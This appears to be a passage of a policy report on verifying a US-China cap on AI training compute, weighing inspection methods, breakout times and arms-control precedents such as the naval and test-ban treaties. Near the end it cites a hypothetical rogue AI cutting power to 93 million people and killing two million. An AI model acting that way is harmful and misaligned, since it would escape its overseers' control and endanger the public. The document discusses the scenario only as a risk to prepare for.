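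The simplest tool is bookkeeping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how many FLOP each customer has used and report the totals to the US Commerce Department's export office twice a year. That is too slow for a low cap. In six months, a customer with 1,000 H100s at half utilisation could perform:

1,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 1.6 × 10^7 seconds = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

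This is eight times MIRI's ceiling. A customer could also spread the work over several providers, so they would have to share information. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably notice workloads that a developer had split up to avoid a rule. But a cloud company would not report these workloads if its own government had told it to ignore them.

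In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) make the operator responsible for showing that the chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little remained for a violation. The operator can do this by limiting the connections between chips or by letting inspectors rerun some of the work.

Limits on connections between chips work because thousands of chips that train one model must constantly exchange results over very fast links. Running a finished model usually requires fast links only within a small group of chips. Inspectors could have the operator divide a data centre into groups, or pods, with slow links between them, and check the wiring without needing to see any code or data. The pods would have to be small, since 1,000 well-connected H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Developers are also learning to train over slower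 connections, which would gradually weaken this method.

Rerunning work takes more steps. The operator logs every job with its code, data and results. Inspectors choose some pieces of the log at random, repeat the calculations on a separate computer and compare the results. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s logs a month of work in pieces of equal size. At half utilisation, the month comes to:

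100,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds = 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.77% of that. If the operator disguised it as other work, and every false piece failed the comparison, the chance that n samples include at least one false piece would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0077)^n

This reaches 95% at about 390 samples. Inspectors could therefore check a large data centre by repeating a small part of its work, as long as the log records everything the chips did.

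That condition is hard to meet exactly. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more arithmetic than the job requires. If inspectors left 1% of this data centre's arithmetic unexplained, that would amount to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a month, enough for a forbidden run. Limits on connections avoid this problem because they hold however inefficient the declared work is.

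An operator could also leave jobs out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic on the cluster's network, so that a verifier could later check whether the declared jobs could have produced it. The device is still a schematic design, and the paper does not address undeclared chips.

Even honestly reported work may not match perfectly when rerun, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time. In a discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one participant put the normal mismatch in current prototypes at 1% and worried that it could hide other work. Another replied that normal errors fall on scattered words, while a different model's output would differ far more, so comparing whole answers should reveal that another model was used.

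False alarms would still be a political problem. If one honest piece in a hundred looked suspicious, 390 samples a month would produce about four false alarms at a single data centre. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. It recommends that engineers learn in advance which errors are normal, and that both governments agree on a procedure for deciding whether each alarm came from a fault or bad faith.

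Even a perfect count of FLOP might not be enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would probably be insufficient. One reason, given in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is that a developer might do banned research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a larger run that inspectors had approved. The inspectors would have to look for unfamiliar methods in the approved run as well as measure its size.

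### Whether undeclared chips exist

Satellites are the least intrusive way to look for hidden data centres, since they need nobody's permission. A data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

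Joshua Clymer tested whether a computer program could identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find largely on this one study, though intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, draw nearly the same power day and night. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and in China the main grid companies belong to the state.

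All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The MIRI draft would combine satellites with purchase records, challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice), intelligence work and whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists protection for whistleblowers among its four kinds of verification. But an engineer who revealed a secret military cluster to a foreign power would probably face prosecution for espionage in either country, even if the treaty promised protection.

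| Method | What it can show | Intrusiveness | State of readiness, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain accounting | Who received which chips | Moderate; opens factory and sales records | Epoch AI has done part of this from public sources; no register between the two countries |
| Location checks by delay | A chip's rough position | Low, but needs the chip's cooperation | Software exists; no arms control use |
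| Satellites | Buildings that house roughly 10,000 chips or more | Very low | Demonstrated on sites that nobody was hiding |
| Power records | Large, steady loads | Moderate; needs the power company | Possible now, but cannot identify AI by itself |
| On-site inspection | Chips, wiring and what staff say | High | Used in other industries; a three-week pilot at OpenAI |
| Limits on connections | That a group of chips cannot join a large run | Low for secrets, but restricts the operator | Proposed |
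| Rerunning samples of work | Whether the log is true | High, unless inspectors can work without seeing the data | Early prototypes |
| Network recording | Whether the log is complete | High, unless secure equipment protects the traffic | Schematic designs |

### How fast a country could break out

Finding a violation matters only if the other side can still respond before the forbidden run is finished. For 100,000 H100s at half utilisation and MIRI's ceiling, the breakout time is:

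10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours

The same calculation for other stocks and ceilings gives:

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 1.74 million (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 19 minutes | 3.2 hours | 13 days |

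The shortest times are theoretical, since engineers would struggle to spread a small run efficiently over so many chips. But even if the 5.6-hour run took a week, monthly inspections would come too late. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs continuous monitoring, or a limit on how many chips a country may keep running.

A higher cap would be much easier to verify. The smallest site that satellites reliably find, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Occasional inspections might be enough for all but the largest sites. But 10^27 FLOP is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so the cap would allow nearly all the training that worries its supporters, and better algorithms would let developers train more capable models under it every year. MIRI's ceiling is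 low enough to reassure people who fear superintelligence, but a developer with a few thousand hidden chips could exceed it within days.

The same two proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. The stricter one caps it at 10^19 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. At half utilisation, such a cluster would again need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The limit would give inspectors time, provided they noticed anyone connecting several clusters.

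Limiting the chips themselves would give more time. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose halting production of chips that can train models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with the model built into the circuits, and these would gradually replace the old ones. A country that broke the agreement would first have to make new training chips. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few companies want them while models change so quickly. The world would also have to retire millions of training chips.

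Under the MIRI draft, operators would switch off chips that inspectors can't check reliably, and inspectors would continuously confirm that they stayed off. This cruder safeguard is technically easy, but the owners would lose the income from those chips.

None of these methods physically stops a government that openly expels the inspectors. The repeated-game calculation included the periods before one side discovers cheating, but leaders also need time to agree that it happened and decide what to do. If that takes two weeks and the breakout time is two days, the training run will be complete before they can act.

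### How accurate an audit would have to be

Dean and Larsen's plan for dividing a company's compute gives the most specific figure for accuracy. They think their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would look for loopholes. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to evade the rules.

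The estimate depends on the company's logs being complete. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry real legal liability. Each report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capabilities. They warn that executives may lie, that staff may conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and that a company may use computing power that it does not record. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. They argue that 6% is achievable, but no company appears to have tested it.

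For a rule about shares of compute, an error of 6% may be tolerable. If a company promises to limit capability research to 20% of its compute, the true figure might be 26%, still far below the 66% in their example. For a cap on training runs, it would be far too large. If the error means 6% of a company's compute, then for OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 it is about 104,000 H100-equivalents:

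104,000 × 5 × 10^14 = 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

In a two-week reporting period, these chips could perform 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 63 times MIRI's ceiling. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take them nearly four months, so the same audit might be good enough for a cap at that level.

The error would probably be larger between rival states. An American company that files a false report risks prosecution in an American court, but no court could punish the Chinese or American government in the same way. A government could also help a company deceive the auditors or stop them from entering a site. The 6% covers only the compute that auditors know about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a developer can get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody monitors. Uncertainty about China's total stock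 is a much bigger problem than a 6% error in its declared accounts.

### Secrets and suspicion

The most informative checks also expose the most secrets. An inspector who reruns training jobs may see the code, the data and the model, which a company spends billions of dollars to develop and its government may regard as a military asset. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a register of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but note that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

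Building monitors into chips would reduce the need for site visits in both countries, but most of the relevant chips are American designs. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control.

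The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had a commercial reason to make Chinese companies wary of American chips. But the suspicion was reasonable. A chip that can report its location to an American server, or that will not run without a licence, gives Washington power over Chinese computing. Washington would be just as reluctant to allow Huawei-designed monitors in OpenAI's data centres.

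Cryptography could let China prove, without handing over its models, that no training run had exceeded the cap. Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct while revealing only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that recent Nvidia chips can already do something like this on a limited scale for information that isn't very sensitive. It says the most sensitive work would require serious investment in both security and verification equipment. Using Nvidia's version would also mean trusting Nvidia's hardware, which the Chinese regulator objected to.

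Proofs that depend on mathematics would suit rivals better than proofs that depend on a trusted chip. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* estimates that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%, but it lists thirteen unsolved problems. Custom verification chips would take six to ten years.

Equipment that both sides build and inspect could be ready sooner. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* doesn't require either side to trust any digital part the other supplies. Simple analogue components, which both sides can examine, copy the network traffic. Equipment in a guarded evaluation room then repeats some of the computation and releases only a report in a format agreed in advance. Engineers from both countries could check each other's results, and mathematical proofs could replace the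 repeated computation once they were practical. The design would still have to withstand attacks by a nation's intelligence services, which is much harder than withstanding cheating by a company.

Neutral inspectors could reduce the fear that inspections are a cover for spying. They might come from countries without a frontier lab and report only whether a site complied. But many people with the necessary skills work for American or Chinese companies, and either government might suspect a neutral country of favouring the other. Scher and colleagues propose that an international technical body coordinate verification, but they also support independent checks by the United States and China. No corps of neutral AI inspectors exists yet, but a government that wanted one could start training it without new technology.

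David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in a LessWrong post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools for verification aren't ready. He writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would let the data centres restart. He says he is not an expert and wrote partly with AI, but the tool designers' timetables support his conclusion. If he is right, a strict cap would immediately cost companies far more than a few large training runs, because they would also lose much of their business with existing models.

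Work on verification tools is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed them at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls on the US government to speed up their development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) argues that early research could lower the cost of verification and the security risks. The Chinese and US governments have not yet practiced verification together. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the measures they announced in September included no means of verification.

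Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team, a group that tries to defeat the verification equipment, that would control its own tests and have to publish the failures. The team would have to include Chinese engineers for its results to mean much in Beijing. It could work with a few hundred ordinary chips and a published model, so neither country would have to reveal secrets, and it could begin long before anyone agreed on a cap. Neither government appears to have proposed such a team.

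## What past arms control suggests

Rival governments have limited their most powerful weapons before, and the limits have usually lasted longer when each side could verify the other's compliance. Four twentieth-century precedents are most relevant to a compute cap. They differ in what the parties limited, whether a rival could count it, who was ahead, and why each side signed.

### Battleships, tests, missiles and germs

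In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3. Japan, the weaker power, accepted the lower limit because its navy was consuming nearly a third of the national budget and its naval minister expected the Americans to outbuild Japan without a treaty. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific.

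Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty after two years. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against signing anything with Beijing, says that years of building to treaty limits had left the other navies badly placed against a rival that no longer obeyed them. That overstates the treaty's effect on the United States, which spent much of the period below its allowance because Congress would not pay for more ships. Cruisers offer a better lesson. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed to build them until a second treaty in 1930. Developers under a compute cap would similarly put their money into whatever the cap did not restrict.

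In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which placed no limits on weapons. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. Underground tests were harder to detect because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests out. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The equivalent for AI would be a compute cap high enough that satellites could find any site able to exceed it quickly.

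The history of strategic missiles is more awkward for supporters of a freeze. President Johnson proposed one in January 1964, when the United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Talks began in November 1969, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't limit the warheads on each missile. During the 1970s both countries more than doubled their strategic warheads, largely by fitting several to one missile. Better algorithms would weaken a FLOP cap in much the same way, by letting developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

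Negotiators later limited warheads as well and added inspections, but this took time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. New START, the last treaty in the series, limited each side to 1,550 strategic warheads and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers".

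The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The United States gave up little by signing, since President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The United States voiced suspicions in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, but it had no right to inspect. Those suspicions contradict the R Street Institute's claim that the countries that complied did not anticipate the violation. In 2001 the United States itself rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, partly because they might expose its companies' secrets, an objection AI companies would also raise.

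| Agreement | What it limited | Could rivals count it? | Who was ahead | Why they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage | Mostly | Britain, with the United States about to overtake it | The cost of the race; the American promise on bases |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Yes, from a distance | United States | Fear after Cuba; public worry about fallout |
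| First strategic arms agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Yes, by satellite | Neither by much | Rough equality |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A whole class of weapons | No | Unclear | Doubts about the weapons' military value |

### China's own choices

China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty and denounced it as an attempt by the nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly. It tested its first nuclear bomb a year later. From the 1980s, it joined most of the arms control treaties open to all countries.

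| Agreement | China's choice | What it cost China |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Refused, 1963 | Would have ruled out its first test |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined, 1984 | Little that anyone could check |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Joined, 1992 | Little; the treaty lets China keep its weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Foreign inspections of its chemical plants |
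| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | An end to testing, after 45 tests |
| Nuclear talks with the United States and Russia | Refuses | Possible limits on a growing arsenal |

China's refusal in the last row is firm. In February 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, because its forces are nowhere near the American level (The Star, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*). Outside estimates in 2025 put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads and the American military's at about 3,700, a ratio of about 6 to 1, which is close to the 7 to 1 ratio in AI compute.

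China is narrowing the nuclear gap. Messmer (2026), of the London think tank Chatham House, cites reports that it is expanding and modernising its arsenal on a scale unmatched by any other member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She also warns that Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project, could set off a new arms race.

In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry and now ambassador to the UN, said China would join nuclear arms talks the next day if the United States agreed to cut its arsenal to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen, so the offer was partly a debating point. But he was describing an equal limit for both countries, which is also the design that would require China to give up the least in AI.

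These choices could mean that China accepts universal rules but resists limits set by a stronger rival. They could equally mean that China signs agreements when it has to give up little, since most of the universal rules required little of it. The two test bans help distinguish these explanations. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so a permanent ban would leave China well behind in experience. China still signed, after finishing a last series of tests. This is the closest it has come to accepting a limit on developing a technology in which it trailed. It suggests that Beijing might accept a compute cap after training the models it thought it needed. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the ban, and in 2026 Trump accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020, which China denied.

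Some of China's agreements don't fit the pattern. In 1997 it accepted equal ceilings on troops near its borders with Russia and three other former Soviet states. Deccan Herald reported in 2023 that China also has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile test launches. Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China, so being weaker doesn't always stop China from making deals. However, relations with Russia were friendly by then, and neither agreement limited China's arsenal.

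The exception most relevant to AI was a 1997 deal with the United States. That October, President Jiang Zemin assured President Clinton that China would end new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in return Clinton let a long-stalled agreement on civilian nuclear technology take effect. China had made a concession to a stronger rival in exchange for access to technology. The United States could offer a roughly similar trade by easing chip controls in return for a cap on compute. However, the 1997 deal restricted China's exports, while a compute cap would restrict what China develops for itself.

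China has been selective about military AI as well. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. At a conference in The Hague in 2023, it endorsed a general call to action but not the declaration that the United States launched there. It also declined to endorse the document from the next conference, in Seoul in 2024, although the United States had not written it alone. Neither country signed at the third conference, in Spain in February 2026. All of these texts were voluntary. Countries have struggled to agree on language about AI elsewhere too. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that negotiators at the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft.

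### Distrust, deceit or weakness

American critics of an AI agreement draw nearly opposite conclusions about what Beijing wants. McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese leaders distrust arms control in general. He says leading strategists in the Chinese military describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He argues that Beijing would treat any limit on China's AI as arms control, and so is extremely unlikely to sign a meaningful one.

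In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China strongly favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to the rules, and because it is behind and gains whenever everyone else slows down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and with Soviet violations during the Cold War.

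China's nuclear record fits McGuire's view better. If Beijing saw treaties as an easy way to constrain the United States, it would have been eager to join nuclear talks, but it has turned them down for years. There is also little evidence that it wants a limit on AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite its 2025 action plan, but the plan calls for more data centres and sets no ceiling. Their worry about cheating is more reasonable. In 1992 China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, and within two years the United States had imposed sanctions over missile technology sent to Pakistan.

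Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment has a simpler explanation. *MAD problem* reports his view that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior party. This explains why China has refused nuclear talks but made deals with Russia, whose technology it has little reason to fear. It also implies that Beijing would become more willing to negotiate as it caught up, much as Moscow did between 1964 and 1969. The Star reported that Zhao told an online briefing in March that Beijing had little incentive to heed American requests. He argued that international pressure on China is falling because some countries may come to see its military build-up as a useful counterweight to American aggression.

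McGuire would rather widen the American lead than let China catch up. He thinks that if China were 18 or 24 months behind instead of eight, it would fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it. He sees two other routes to an agreement: loosening the export controls and hoping that China behaves well, or waiting for a disaster.

Some past cases support McGuire's view. Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 because it expected to lose the race. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in 1983, when American ones arrived in Europe, but four years later Moscow agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. Other cases count against his view. Johnson's freeze failed, and China built its own bomb while both superpowers were pressing it to stop. Pressure seems to work better on a country that thinks it can't catch up, and McGuire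 says China believes it can catch up.

Dodge and Hochberg would forgo an agreement and have the United States deny China chips, tools and talent for as long as it can. They cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of that technology, and some of the people the programme trained, ended up in weapons programmes. Anyone who proposes giving China chips in exchange for a compute cap would have to address this precedent, because the chips would shorten China's breakout time.

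The R Street Institute is less hostile to diplomacy. It favours continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, as long as the talks do not lead to enforceable limits. A country can leave a treaty openly, as Japan did, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and either way the country that complied is worse off. This argument is sound against a cap that nobody could check, but weaker against one with inspectors. The institute quickly dismisses that possibility because it says AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It was referring to a model's parameters, which are a poor guide to capability. Training compute is a closer equivalent, since it measures capability imperfectly, much as tonnage measured a navy's strength.

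### Whether a disaster has to come first

McGuire argues that China is sceptical partly because it has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. He writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within nine months. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* similarly argues that governments have often regulated new technologies because of specific shocks rather than years of abstract debate.

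The United States and the Soviet Union were already working on arms control before the Cuban missile crisis. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allows inspections. Fear in 1962 helped them finish an agreement that diplomats had already prepared. Limits on missiles took another decade, and the humiliation of backing down gave Moscow a reason to build more missiles first. An AI disaster might likewise bring a better hotline and a ban on something conspicuous within months, while making the country that felt weaker more determined to catch up. Countries agreed to the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention without a comparable crisis.

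China has also had a nuclear scare. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, its leaders feared a nuclear attack so much that they left Beijing. They responded by digging shelters and improving relations with Washington, but they signed no arms agreement with Moscow. The writer Sebastian Mallaby said in The Wire China that Biden administration officials had told him China has no "muscle memory" of the Cuban missile crisis. But when he spent eight days touring Chinese companies and AI institutes, his hosts brought up AI safety before he did.

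Some Chinese experts also think cooperation may take a shock. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in September that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. He was talking about a working group of officials, a far smaller step than a cap. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing manages the release of open models. She expects Beijing to withhold details of the incident, as it did with COVID-19, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A disaster in a Chinese lab could therefore frighten Washington while leaving it less well informed.

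Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risk, interviewed arms control negotiators in 2026 and published its findings as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Liron Shapira said on his podcast that the post was based on interviews with "the top arms control negotiators" and concluded that there will be no treaty if things continue as they are. His description doesn't include how many people Gladstone interviewed or how it chose them. The selection matters because veterans of the talks with Moscow know especially well how treaties fail, but they may also judge AI by what was possible with missiles.

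Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone, told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In July, Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* had treated his position as a sign that American China hawks would favour treaties once they understood the technology. His objection does not apply to an executive agreement, which is close to what he now expects. He imagines a rogue AI cutting off power to 93 million people for a month and killing two million of them. He thinks Trump would then deal directly with Xi and would have to be sure that China had stopped.

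Harris says no technology can yet confirm that, so the brothers want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement now. This is their own forecast, and the negotiators may not share it. But their advice is consistent with the history of the test ban. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

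### Where the comparison breaks down

Treaties limiting battleships and missiles saved money for the governments that bought them, while a compute cap would cost companies money. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to undermine the 1927 naval talks in Geneva, and the talks failed. AI companies have far more at stake than the shipbuilders did.

Limits on commercial products can still work. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites the protection of the ozone layer as a case of rivals tackling a shared threat. China joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1991, after the treaty had given developing countries ten extra years to comply and richer countries had agreed to a fund to help them. When factories in eastern China later made a banned chemical in secret, foreign monitoring stations detected it in the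 air, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. But manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while AI developers have no substitute for compute.

Chips are also general-purpose. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to apply the logic of counting and capping weapons to a technology that can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. That is a good objection to a treaty on AI as a whole. A compute cap is meant to avoid this problem by limiting chips and training runs, which inspectors can at least partly count. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works somewhat like this. Its inspectors visit ordinary factories because the same ingredients can make pesticides or nerve gas. They can test samples for forbidden substances, whereas the owners of a model from a forbidden training run can copy it and hide it on a few disks.

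The biggest difference is speed. Japan was free of its naval limits from the end of 1936, and its first giant battleship, the Yamato, entered service five years later. A country with 100,000 H100s could in theory exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling in under six hours. Diplomacy would also have to move faster than it ever has. If better algorithms and larger training runs together raise a lab's effective compute 15-fold a year, then over nine months, the gap between the Cuban crisis and the test ban, it would grow by:

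15^0.75 = 7.6

If negotiators worked as quickly as those of 1963, the limit they agreed on would therefore be designed for models built with about an eighth of the effective compute available when they signed. They would also need to agree on how to revise it.
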